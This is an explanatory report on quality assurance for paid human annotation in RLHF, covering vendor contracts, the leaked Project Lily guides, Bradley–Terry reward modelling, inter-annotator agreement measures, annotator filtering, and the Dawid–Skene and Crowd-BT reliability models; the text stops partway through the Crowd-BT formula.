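# Quality Assurance for Outsourced Human Feedback in Frontier Model Training

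## How paid human judgments become training data

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. After this stage, called pre-training, the model reproduces whatever patterns the writing contained, including harmful ones. To turn it into an assistant, AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train it further on people's judgments of its answers. Paid annotators compare answers, rate them, criticize them or write better ones. Laboratories usually buy this work from vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators. Quality assurance checks whether the work is good enough to train on.

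Much of the work has no answer key. Anyone can see that labeling a photograph of a cat as a dog is a mistake, but picking the colder of two condolence letters may be a mistake or a matter of taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the difficulty that annotators may legitimately prefer different answers, so a label typically has no true value to check it against.

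Laboratories also publish little about how they handle these problems. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls good data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with its collection methods. Outsiders therefore rely on leaked documents, open datasets and studies of crowd platforms, which describe different people working under different conditions.

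The standard method for training a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators have ranked the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score meant to reflect those rankings. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators take part only in the first step, but all the later steps depend on their rankings.

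### The order and the contract

In Lambert's account, a laboratory buying human judgments first finds a vendor with spare capacity, which can be hard for a small or unknown customer. The two sides then agree on written instructions, often long documents full of corner cases and priorities. For scarce skills such as mathematics and coding, the laboratory has to book annotators weeks ahead.

Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, runs for six weeks, with the vendor delivering a batch every week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. But a team without a working training pipeline cannot tell the vendor what to fix, and it may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert also describes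 a recurring pattern of vendors delivering what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Laboratories are in a hurry because preference data loses value as the model changes. The data works best when it is "on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, because writing style differs between model families. A laboratory that discovers a quality problem in month three therefore cannot expect relabeling to restore the old batch's original value. Lambert thinks laboratories probably spend millions of dollars on datasets that never contribute to a final model, and treats this as a normal business expense.

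### What the laboratory buys

The classic product is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer is better. It is appealing because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The label only compares the two answers, though, so the better one may still be wrong.

Annotators often give more detail than the training label includes. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie. Anthropic reduced those eight points to a choice between A and B when it trained its reward model, so it treated a weak preference the same as a strong one.

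A rating scores one answer by itself, say from one to five. Developers can turn ratings into preference pairs by matching the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Some projects also ask for a critique, a written account of what is wrong with the answer. A critique takes longer than a click, but it gives a later checker some evidence of whether the annotator read the answer.

Laboratories also buy complete answers written by people, which the model learns to imitate. Early assistants relied heavily on these. The answers do not have to be based on the current model's output, so Lambert describes buying them as less time-sensitive.

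The remaining product is the rubric, a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an answer. A rubric for a legal brief might award points for citing the controlling case and deduct them for missing a deadline. Once an expert has written a rubric, a laboratory can apply it to any number of answers. Rubrics need separate checks because a mistaken criterion affects every answer graded with it, whereas a mistaken preference label affects only one pair.

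### One judgment inside Project Lily

The best public view of an annotator's screen comes from material that the technology news site 404 Media obtained in September 2026. The leak included instruction guides, chat channels and real user prompts from an OpenAI program known internally as Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors work on the program. The press calls them "prompt reviewers", although they do the work of annotators.

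The annotator opens a dashboard and chooses a task. A real prompt from a ChatGPT user appears, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The work then has three stages:

1. The annotator reads the prompt.
2. The annotator summarizes what the user seems to be asking for.
3. The annotator rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT generated.

Whatever OpenAI's reason for the summary, it is useful for quality control. A checker can compare it with the prompt to see whether the annotator understood the request, even if the checker and annotator prefer different answers.

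Much of the grading concerns style. The guides define an excellent response partly as one whose style is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Annotators look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a second-hand account of the leak. ChatGPT is allowed to say it found some information, but not to claim a cook's tastes or a shared experience. It is less clear whether annotators grade factual accuracy. The guide that Cox quotes includes accurate help in its definition of an excellent response, while Tech Times UK reports that the project does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. These accounts could both be true if another team checks facts, but then a high Project Lily rating is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

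One worker said the job paid more than $50 an hour and described it as very rote, with rules that constantly changed and often conflicted. Changing rules complicate later attempts to measure quality. If the rule on warmth changes on a Tuesday, two careful people who label the same answer, one on Monday and the other on Wednesday, can disagree even though both followed instructions.

ChatGPT users do not see the review process, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor analyzing their chats. Annotators do not see a username, but a summary above the prompt sometimes describes what the user has previously used ChatGPT for and where the user may live. OpenAI runs conversations through a filtering model that removes personal details, and acknowledges that some get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*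 (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and removes account identifiers first.

In this arrangement, one person writes the prompt and another judges the answers. Lambert raises this separation as an open question in the field, since people who grade answers to their own prompts may reward agreement with themselves. But the Lily annotator has to guess what a stranger wanted and cannot ask them.

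A reviewer, often another contractor, then checks the annotators' work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document showing that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers on such projects look at finished work and, among other things, watch for signs that a chatbot wrote it, which vendors have dismissed people for. They see the text and may see that someone finished suspiciously fast, but they cannot see whether the annotator read the material. Other projects use several checks. At Handshake AI, a vendor that supplies OpenAI with tasks written by professionals, the material goes through two sets of reviews, one of them by an expert in the relevant industry, before OpenAI carries out a third.

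The laboratory at the end of the supply chain can read the labels it receives and grade some of them again, but it cannot directly observe how much care went into them. Liu and colleagues treat this as the central economic problem of the trade, because the effort of careful labeling falls on the annotator.

### From labels to a reward model

Suppose the judgment survives all this and enters a dataset as a preference pair. To train a reward model on it, a developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score that the reward model gives to answer *y* on prompt *x*. The probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is then

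$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The right-hand form contains only the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, so a score has no meaning by itself. Solving for the gap gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 80% of people prefer the first answer, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 99% preference gives about 4.6.

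Fitting runs this reasoning backwards, from choices to scores. For each pair, call the answer that the annotator preferred *y*ᵥ and the other *y*ₗ. The developer adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum \ln P(y_v \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The loss on a pair is small when the model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. It is 0.22 at 80%, 0.69 at 50%, and 1.61 at 20%, where the model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. If a pair has ten labels, eight for answer A and two for answer B, the total loss is −8 ln *P* − 2 ln(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's probability for A. This is smallest at *P* = 0.8, so the fitted gap is the same 1.39. Real datasets need not contain ten labels for any pair, because one set of parameters scores every answer and the model can combine information from thousands of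 similar comparisons.

The two dissenting labels could reflect either real preferences or random clicking. The standard method treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a population, an assumption that Liu and colleagues say the field has adopted largely without noticing. Under that assumption, one person in five prefers answer B. But A would also get 80% of the labels if everybody preferred it and annotators clicked at random on 40% of the items, because half of the random clicks would land on A (60% + 20% = 80%). The reward model ends up with a gap of 1.39 in both cases, and which case produced the labels cannot be determined from the vote count.

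Once fitted, the reward model scores new answers that no person has read, and those scores guide the language model's training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labeled pairs to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### From screened labelers to hired professionals

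Two projects from 2022 chose their labelers differently. OpenAI researchers working on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, labeled test items themselves and favored candidates whose labels matched theirs. Anthropic did little screening of workers for its project to train a helpful and harmless assistant. It largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that variety would be as useful as closer checking of a smaller dataset.

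The two policies suit different jobs, which Coyne calls *extension*, *evidence* and *authority*. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how a system should behave, as representatives of the public. Screening people for agreement with the laboratory suits extension, but it is a poor way to learn what the public thinks because it removes people who disagree. Letting workers use their own ideas of harm is closer to gathering evidence about a community, though a pool of crowd workers is hardly a representative sample of one. Whether a label counts as an error therefore depends on what the laboratory hired the annotator to do, and Coyne finds that developers often leave this unstated.

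Since then, a growing share of the judgments bought has come from people with professional credentials. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor that works on OpenAI projects, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). Its contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief. Advertised rates run from $10 an hour for some bilingual work to $150 for finance experts.

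Handshake AI had about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers on a single OpenAI project, Stagecraft, in spring 2026, according to Digital Today, citing Business Insider. Each freelancer takes on a job persona from their own industry, writes a request as if to a colleague, and specifies the finished product. In one example, a specialist nurse asks for a ten-page review of the medical literature on a disease.

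These headcounts cannot be added together, because Mercor's figure covers hires over a year, Stagecraft's covers people on one project, and one person can work for several vendors. The older kind of work has not disappeared either. Project Lily, which involved rote judgments of tone, was running in the same year.

### Random and systematic error

Errors in all this work are either random, favoring no particular kind of answer, or systematic, leaning the same way across items or annotators. A contractor who has trained models for several AI companies told Cox of making both kinds, the first by paying no attention and choosing at random, and the second by deliberately choosing the worst answer.

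Systematic error seldom requires bad intent, and sabotage is an extreme case. Lambert lists several biases that conscientious people share, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with them. The opening words of an answer also sway people more than they should. Collecting more labels reduces random error, because stray clicks in opposite directions tend to cancel, but it doesn't correct a bias that the additional annotators share.

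Laboratories need to inspect individual annotators' work because the trained model is unlikely to reveal who did poor work. The saboteur doubted that it would, since hundreds of other people were also rating, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose 300 annotators contribute equally, and careful annotators prefer answer A in a particular pair 80% of the time. If one of the 300 guesses on everything, A's expected share falls from 80% to 79.9%, and the reward gap falls from 1.386 to 1.380. If that person reverses every label instead, the share falls to 79.8% and the gap to 1.374. A laboratory would be unlikely to detect such a small change among the other differences between two training runs.

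Liu and colleagues give general reasons why a finished model's performance is a poor measure of one annotator's work. It reflects the labels of everyone who worked on the model, the results come late, and they are noisy because developers use dozens of benchmarks whose scores need not rise and fall together. A six-week contract may well be over before the results are in. To isolate one annotator's effect, the laboratory would have to train the model again without that person's labels, then do the same for each of the other 299. A habit that all 300 shared could show up plainly in the finished model, but it would not point to any one of them.

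## What agreement between annotators shows

It is hard to judge any one person's labels from the finished model, so vendors and laboratories give the same items to two or more annotators and count how often their labels match. This check is cheap and needs no answer key, but annotators can agree by luck or because they share a mistake, and careful annotators can disagree.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

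The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is raw agreement, the fraction of items on which two annotators give the same label. But inattentive annotators also agree sometimes. Two annotators who toss coins to choose between answers A and B will agree on half the pairs.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this luck. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected if each annotator kept using the labels in the same proportions but ignored the items. Then

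$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If both annotators choose A half the time, they will match by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. Raw agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

On a scale with several steps, "A is slightly better" is closer to "A is better" than to "B is much better". Weighted kappa accounts for this distance. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

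Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the 73% example, alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.50 = 0.46, the same as kappa. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items.

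Both statistics are hard to interpret when almost every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, yet kappa was −0.010. Both annotators had accepted nearly everything, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Their agreement shows that most of the material was acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether they could spot the exceptions. The same problem arises with safety labels when harmful answers are rare.

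### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with the same probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.84, so fairly accurate annotators can still have agreement that sounds poor. If all the errors come from random guessing, each annotator judges about 68% of the items carefully and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. This 68% is the annotator's careful share (η), and in the balanced two-way case kappa equals η².

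If the annotators' errors are not independent, the accuracy estimate can be far too high. The two annotators disagree on 27% of pairs, and exactly one of them is wrong on each of those, so their average accuracy is 86.5% minus the share of pairs on which both are wrong. If their errors are independent, that share is about 2.6% and their accuracy is about 84%. But if both favor long answers and are wrong together on 20% of pairs, their accuracy is 66.5%, with the same 73% agreement and kappa. Annotators who consult the same chatbot can also inflate agreement this way.

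Accuracy is undefined when there is no right answer. If 84% of careful annotators prefer one answer in every pair and 16% prefer the other, two of them will agree 73% of the time without either making a mistake. Agreement is also 73% if annotators all agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%.

Extra labels can rule out some of these possibilities. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs of summaries on which opinion was evenly split, a majority of three would have matched the researchers no better than one label did. If labelers and researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, agreement would rise to about 78%, close to what happened. But the same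 rise would occur if tastes split 83–17 on every pair, so this test does not separate mistakes from minority preferences.

### Published rates

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published from 2018 to 2025. They found that papers often omit agreement values and other details. Only 18.7% of the tasks, for example, included information about how annotators were trained.

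OpenAI gave early figures on annotator agreement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes the HelpSteer series of open datasets. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200 annotators but collected only one rating per answer, so agreement can't be measured. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describe three later datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, another open dataset.

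| Year | Task | Annotators | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Choose the best of four texts | OpenAI researchers; labelers from the vendor Scale AI | Between researchers 60%; researchers with labelers 38% (sentiment) and 46% (summaries) | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* |
| 2020 | Choose the better of two summaries | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 72% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
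| 2022 | Rank answers for InstructGPT | Contractors | 72.6% among those who labeled training data; 77.3% in a separate group | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| 2022 | Choose the more helpful or harmless reply | Crowd workers compared with Anthropic researchers | About 63% | Anthropic's 2022 assistant project |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2: rate helpfulness on five points | About 1,000 people in the US, through Scale AI | Weighted κ 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the final data | Wang and colleagues |
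| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference: compare two answers | Three to five per pair, through Scale AI | Weighted κ 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered | Wang and colleagues |
| 2024 | MultiPref: compare two answers | Four per pair | Weighted κ 0.268, unfiltered | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference: compare two answers | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through Scale AI and Translated | Weighted κ 0.890, filtered | Wang and colleagues |

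These figures can't be compared directly because the rate of chance agreement depends on the number of options. On a four-way choice with equally popular options, two people would agree 25% of the time by chance, so the researchers' 60% agreement in 2019 is a kappa of about 0.47. That is almost the same as the kappa for 73% agreement on a two-way choice. The 38% agreement between researchers and labelers is a kappa of only 0.17. Anthropic's 63% also compares two different groups, and could be low because they applied different standards, even if both were careful.

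Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are. On the 2020 summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but labels given after a discussion are not independent.

Most of the rise in the HelpSteer2-Preference agreement figure comes from filtering. The team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. This raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878. This kind of filtering raises agreement even when annotators pay no attention. If five annotators chose between A and B by coin toss, at least three would always match, and keeping only those three would produce perfect agreement. The filtered data may well be better to train on, but 0.489 better reflects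 how the annotators worked. For HelpSteer2, the vendor and the research team together excluded about half of all annotations.

Filtering also hides differences between groups of workers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa after filtering was 0.894 for annotators with science degrees, 0.897 for those with software experience, and 0.896 for generalists.

### Why careful people disagree

Annotators may disagree because they are careless, read unclear instructions differently, want different things from an answer, or have no settled opinion about it. A careless annotator will miss easy items and contradict their own earlier labels. Someone who misreads the instructions may label consistently, then change once a supervisor clarifies what the instructions mean. Annotators who want different things from an answer will still disagree after the clarification. Someone with no settled opinion can read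 everything closely and still answer differently a week later.

HelpSteer2 gives some evidence that clearer instructions raise agreement. During collection, NVIDIA's team and Scale AI settled questions such as whether a coherent answer has to fit the earlier conversation, and how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. But Scale AI was also removing untrusted annotators and outlying labels, so the clarifications explain only part of the rise. A vendor's training may affect labels too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's stayed near the middle of the scale. NVIDIA's team suspects that the vendors' habits caused the difference, but notes that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

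Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on differences of taste. They found that annotators preferred opposite answers, with at least one feeling strongly, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They conclude that individual taste explains most disagreement. However, they inferred annotators' motives from the answers, so they could easily have attributed a random click to length when one answer was long and the other short.

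In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, rather than choose one. Three people judged each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so keeping only one would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted. One of their examples is the country's independence date, which can be 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for the larger federation of Malaysia.

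The 79% figure is weak evidence that participants held different but sensible views. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to separate conflicts of values from arbitrary labels. They had GPT-4o compare each pair of answers on each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs. Where at least one principle favored an answer and none favored the other, human annotators still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Those labels look more like errors than value judgments, if GPT-4o applied the principles correctly.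 But the principles came from a separate project, and the annotators may have cared about something not on the list.

### One dataset under two sets of conditions

If some items are ambiguous, people should disagree about the same ones however the task is set up. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper, using 720 items from Anthropic's data. Thirty-three graduate students labeled the items in two formats. In one, they rated each answer from one to five. In the other, they chose the better of two answers and said how much better it was. Each item had the same two annotators in both formats.

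Overall agreement was similar for ratings (weighted kappa 0.48) and comparisons (0.43), which counts against the common belief that comparisons give more reliable labels. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, a student's two judgments of the same pair were identical 60% of the time. Direct comparisons by two different students matched 59% of the time.

The students also disagreed about different items in each format. Disagreement in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with disagreement in the other, and the overlap between the two sets of highly contested items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task and the choice of annotators than on the items. They also collected labels from language models, which agreed with each other more than the students did.

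The experiment probably understates how much the items themselves contribute to disagreement. With only two labels per item, which items look contested depends largely on chance, so the two lists would differ somewhat even if some items really were harder. The observed overlap was about double the roughly 0.11 expected from unrelated lists. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the students could have used different standards in the two formats.

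### Labels without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same happens in annotation. It distinguishes genuine preferences from three other sources of annotators' answers: "non-attitudes", where no preference exists; preferences that people construct on the spot, which shift with whatever the question brings to mind; and measurement artifacts, such as misreading the task.

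They propose four diagnostics:

- Show the same item again later.
- Reword an item without changing its meaning.
- Change the order of presentation.
- Compare a person's answers across items that involve the same value.

None of these will catch an annotator who consistently understands "helpful" in an unusual way.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In 44 cases, the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, the 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They also relied on the content to assign categories, so contradictory ratings of a greeting counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. One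 person, for example, had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A bored person moving a slider could produce the same numbers, but the researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

Rewording a prompt can change how the same person rates it. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

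They then measured each annotator's inconsistency across whole themes, such as privacy. They divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance within random groups of their ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

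The paper's appendix supports a smaller number than the published 18.6%. In its simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the pool changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, which does not measure the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Some verdicts would also change if a laboratory dropped any half of the pool, because the PluriHarms designers sought out prompts that divide people.

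### Whether filtering removes noise or minority views

The case for filtering is that unstable answers should count less than stable ones, especially if they push the average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter does not appear to disproportionately exclude a recognizable group.

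But their theme-based measure can count discernment as inconsistency. Prompts about privacy range from trivial to serious. Someone who rates the trivial ones low and the serious ones high will have widely spread scores, while someone who rates them all 90 will look consistent. Removing the first person makes the verdicts stricter and discards a reasonable way of judging. And although demographics did not predict inconsistency scores, people's traits can still shape their opinions. *PluriHarms* reports that education and past experience of toxicity, in combination with the content of a prompt, help explain who finds it harmful.

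Filtering annotators by their agreement with others is riskier still, because it removes people with a steady minority view along with careless workers. HelpSteer2's vendor used such a filter, removing annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest. Self-contradiction on identical items is a better reason to remove someone, since an annotator who gives the same unpopular answer twice probably means it. Weighting annotators by estimated reliability is gentler than removing them, but it can also reduce the influence of people with minority views.

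Filtering also does not reliably improve the trained model. In OpenAI's 2020 project, leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help the reward model, and including low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them. These results are for summaries, where the researchers had a fairly definite idea of a good answer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

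### Which standard fits the job

How much disagreement a laboratory should accept depends on which of Coyne's three roles its annotators have: extension, evidence or authority.

When annotators are hired to extend the designers' own judgment, the designers' labels are the right standard and disagreement with them is error. The InstructGPT team set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers when it screened labelers. That was demanding, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of summaries.

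If annotators provide evidence about facts, agreement is still useful, because independent people who look carefully should converge. If they provide evidence about what a community thinks, the division of opinion is the result. The laboratory should then check whether its sample resembles the community and keep the proportions instead of reducing them to a majority label. Anthropic's 63% agreement would be a poor score if its annotators were hired to imitate its researchers, but not if they were hired to report their own idea of harm.

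Annotators with authority do not have to agree with each other or with the designers. Coyne regards the authority role as incompatible with extension, because selecting people who share the designers' views removes the independence that gave them authority. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions cause some of the low agreement in published work. For example, InstructGPT's labelers had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", an instruction that leaves open whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own judgment.

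Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. For a single medical answer, a laboratory could check tone against its own style guide, ask doctors about the facts, and ask a representative sample of the public whether the wording is offensive. A kappa of 0.4 on tone would suggest that the guide is unclear or the annotators careless, while the same kappa on offensiveness might accurately reflect a divided public.

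## Statistical models of annotator reliability

Agreement rates describe a pair or a pool of annotators, but a vendor deciding whom to keep needs to know which individuals tend to be wrong. When nobody has the right answers, the main evidence is which annotators agree with each other, and with three or more annotators this can be enough to identify the less reliable ones.

Suppose three annotators choose between A and B on the same large set of items. Every item has a right answer, A and B are right equally often, and the annotators err independently. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. If annotators *i* and *j* have accuracies *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, they agree on a fraction

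$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2q_i-1)(2q_j-1)}{2}$$

of the items. The first annotator therefore agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other only 52% of the time. Someone who knew only these three rates could work backwards to the first annotator's accuracy:

$$(2q_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

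So 2*q*₁ − 1 is 0.8 and *q*₁ is 0.9. Two annotators would give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies, so the earlier estimate of 84% had to assume that both annotators were equally accurate.

The calculation has two weaknesses that more elaborate methods share. It needs a lot of data, because an agreement rate measured on 100 items has a standard error of about five percentage points, too large to separate 58% from 52% reliably. It also has a second solution, because 0.64 has a negative square root, which would make the first annotator right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Both solutions fit the agreement rates equally well, so choosing the positive root means assuming that most annotators are right more often than not.

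### Dawid and Skene's method

The standard method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable. Their model assumes that each item has a true label that nobody sees, and it describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label when a particular label is true. An annotator who checks answers for harm might have this one:

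| True label | Annotator chooses "harmless" | Annotator chooses "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95% | 5% |
| Harmful | 40% | 60% |

If 90% of the answers are harmless, this annotator is right 91.5% of the time but misses 40% of the harmful answers. The matrix records the two kinds of error separately. A "harmful" label from this annotator is strong evidence, because it is 12 times as likely for a harmful answer as for a harmless one (60% against 5%). A "harmless" label is much weaker evidence that the answer is harmless.

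The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew the true labels could count each annotator's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the probable true labels. Dawid and Skene's procedure, called expectation-maximization or EM, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct and calculate each annotator's confusion matrix, along with how common each true label is.
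3. Use those matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Write π*ₜ* for the share of items whose true label is *t*, and *C*⁽ʲ⁾(*t*, *k*) for the probability that annotator *j* gives label *k* when *t* is true. The third step is then

$$P(\text{true label} = t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}(t, k_j)$$

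where *k*ⱼ is the label that annotator *j* gave. Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. Recent versions such as *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) keep that assumption.

Suppose that, of the three annotators above, the one with 90% accuracy labels an item B and the two with 60% accuracy label it A. A and B are equally likely beforehand. The first annotator's label favors B by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Each of the other labels favors A by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and together they favor A by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The odds for B are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so B is 80% likely to be right even though the majority chose A.

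In the next round, this item adds 0.8 of a correct label to the first annotator's record and 0.2 to each of the others'. A majority vote would have marked the first annotator wrong and the other two right. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and each round fits the data at least as well as the one before. But it can settle on a local optimum rather than the best overall solution, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

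### Reliability in preference pairs

Dawid and Skene's model treats every item separately. In preference data the same answer may appear in several pairs, and some pairs are closer than others. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model to take account of both facts. They called the result Crowd-BT. If *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, and *q*ₖ is the probability that annotator *k* reports the true preference and not its reverse, then

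$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k P + (1-q_k)(1-P)$$

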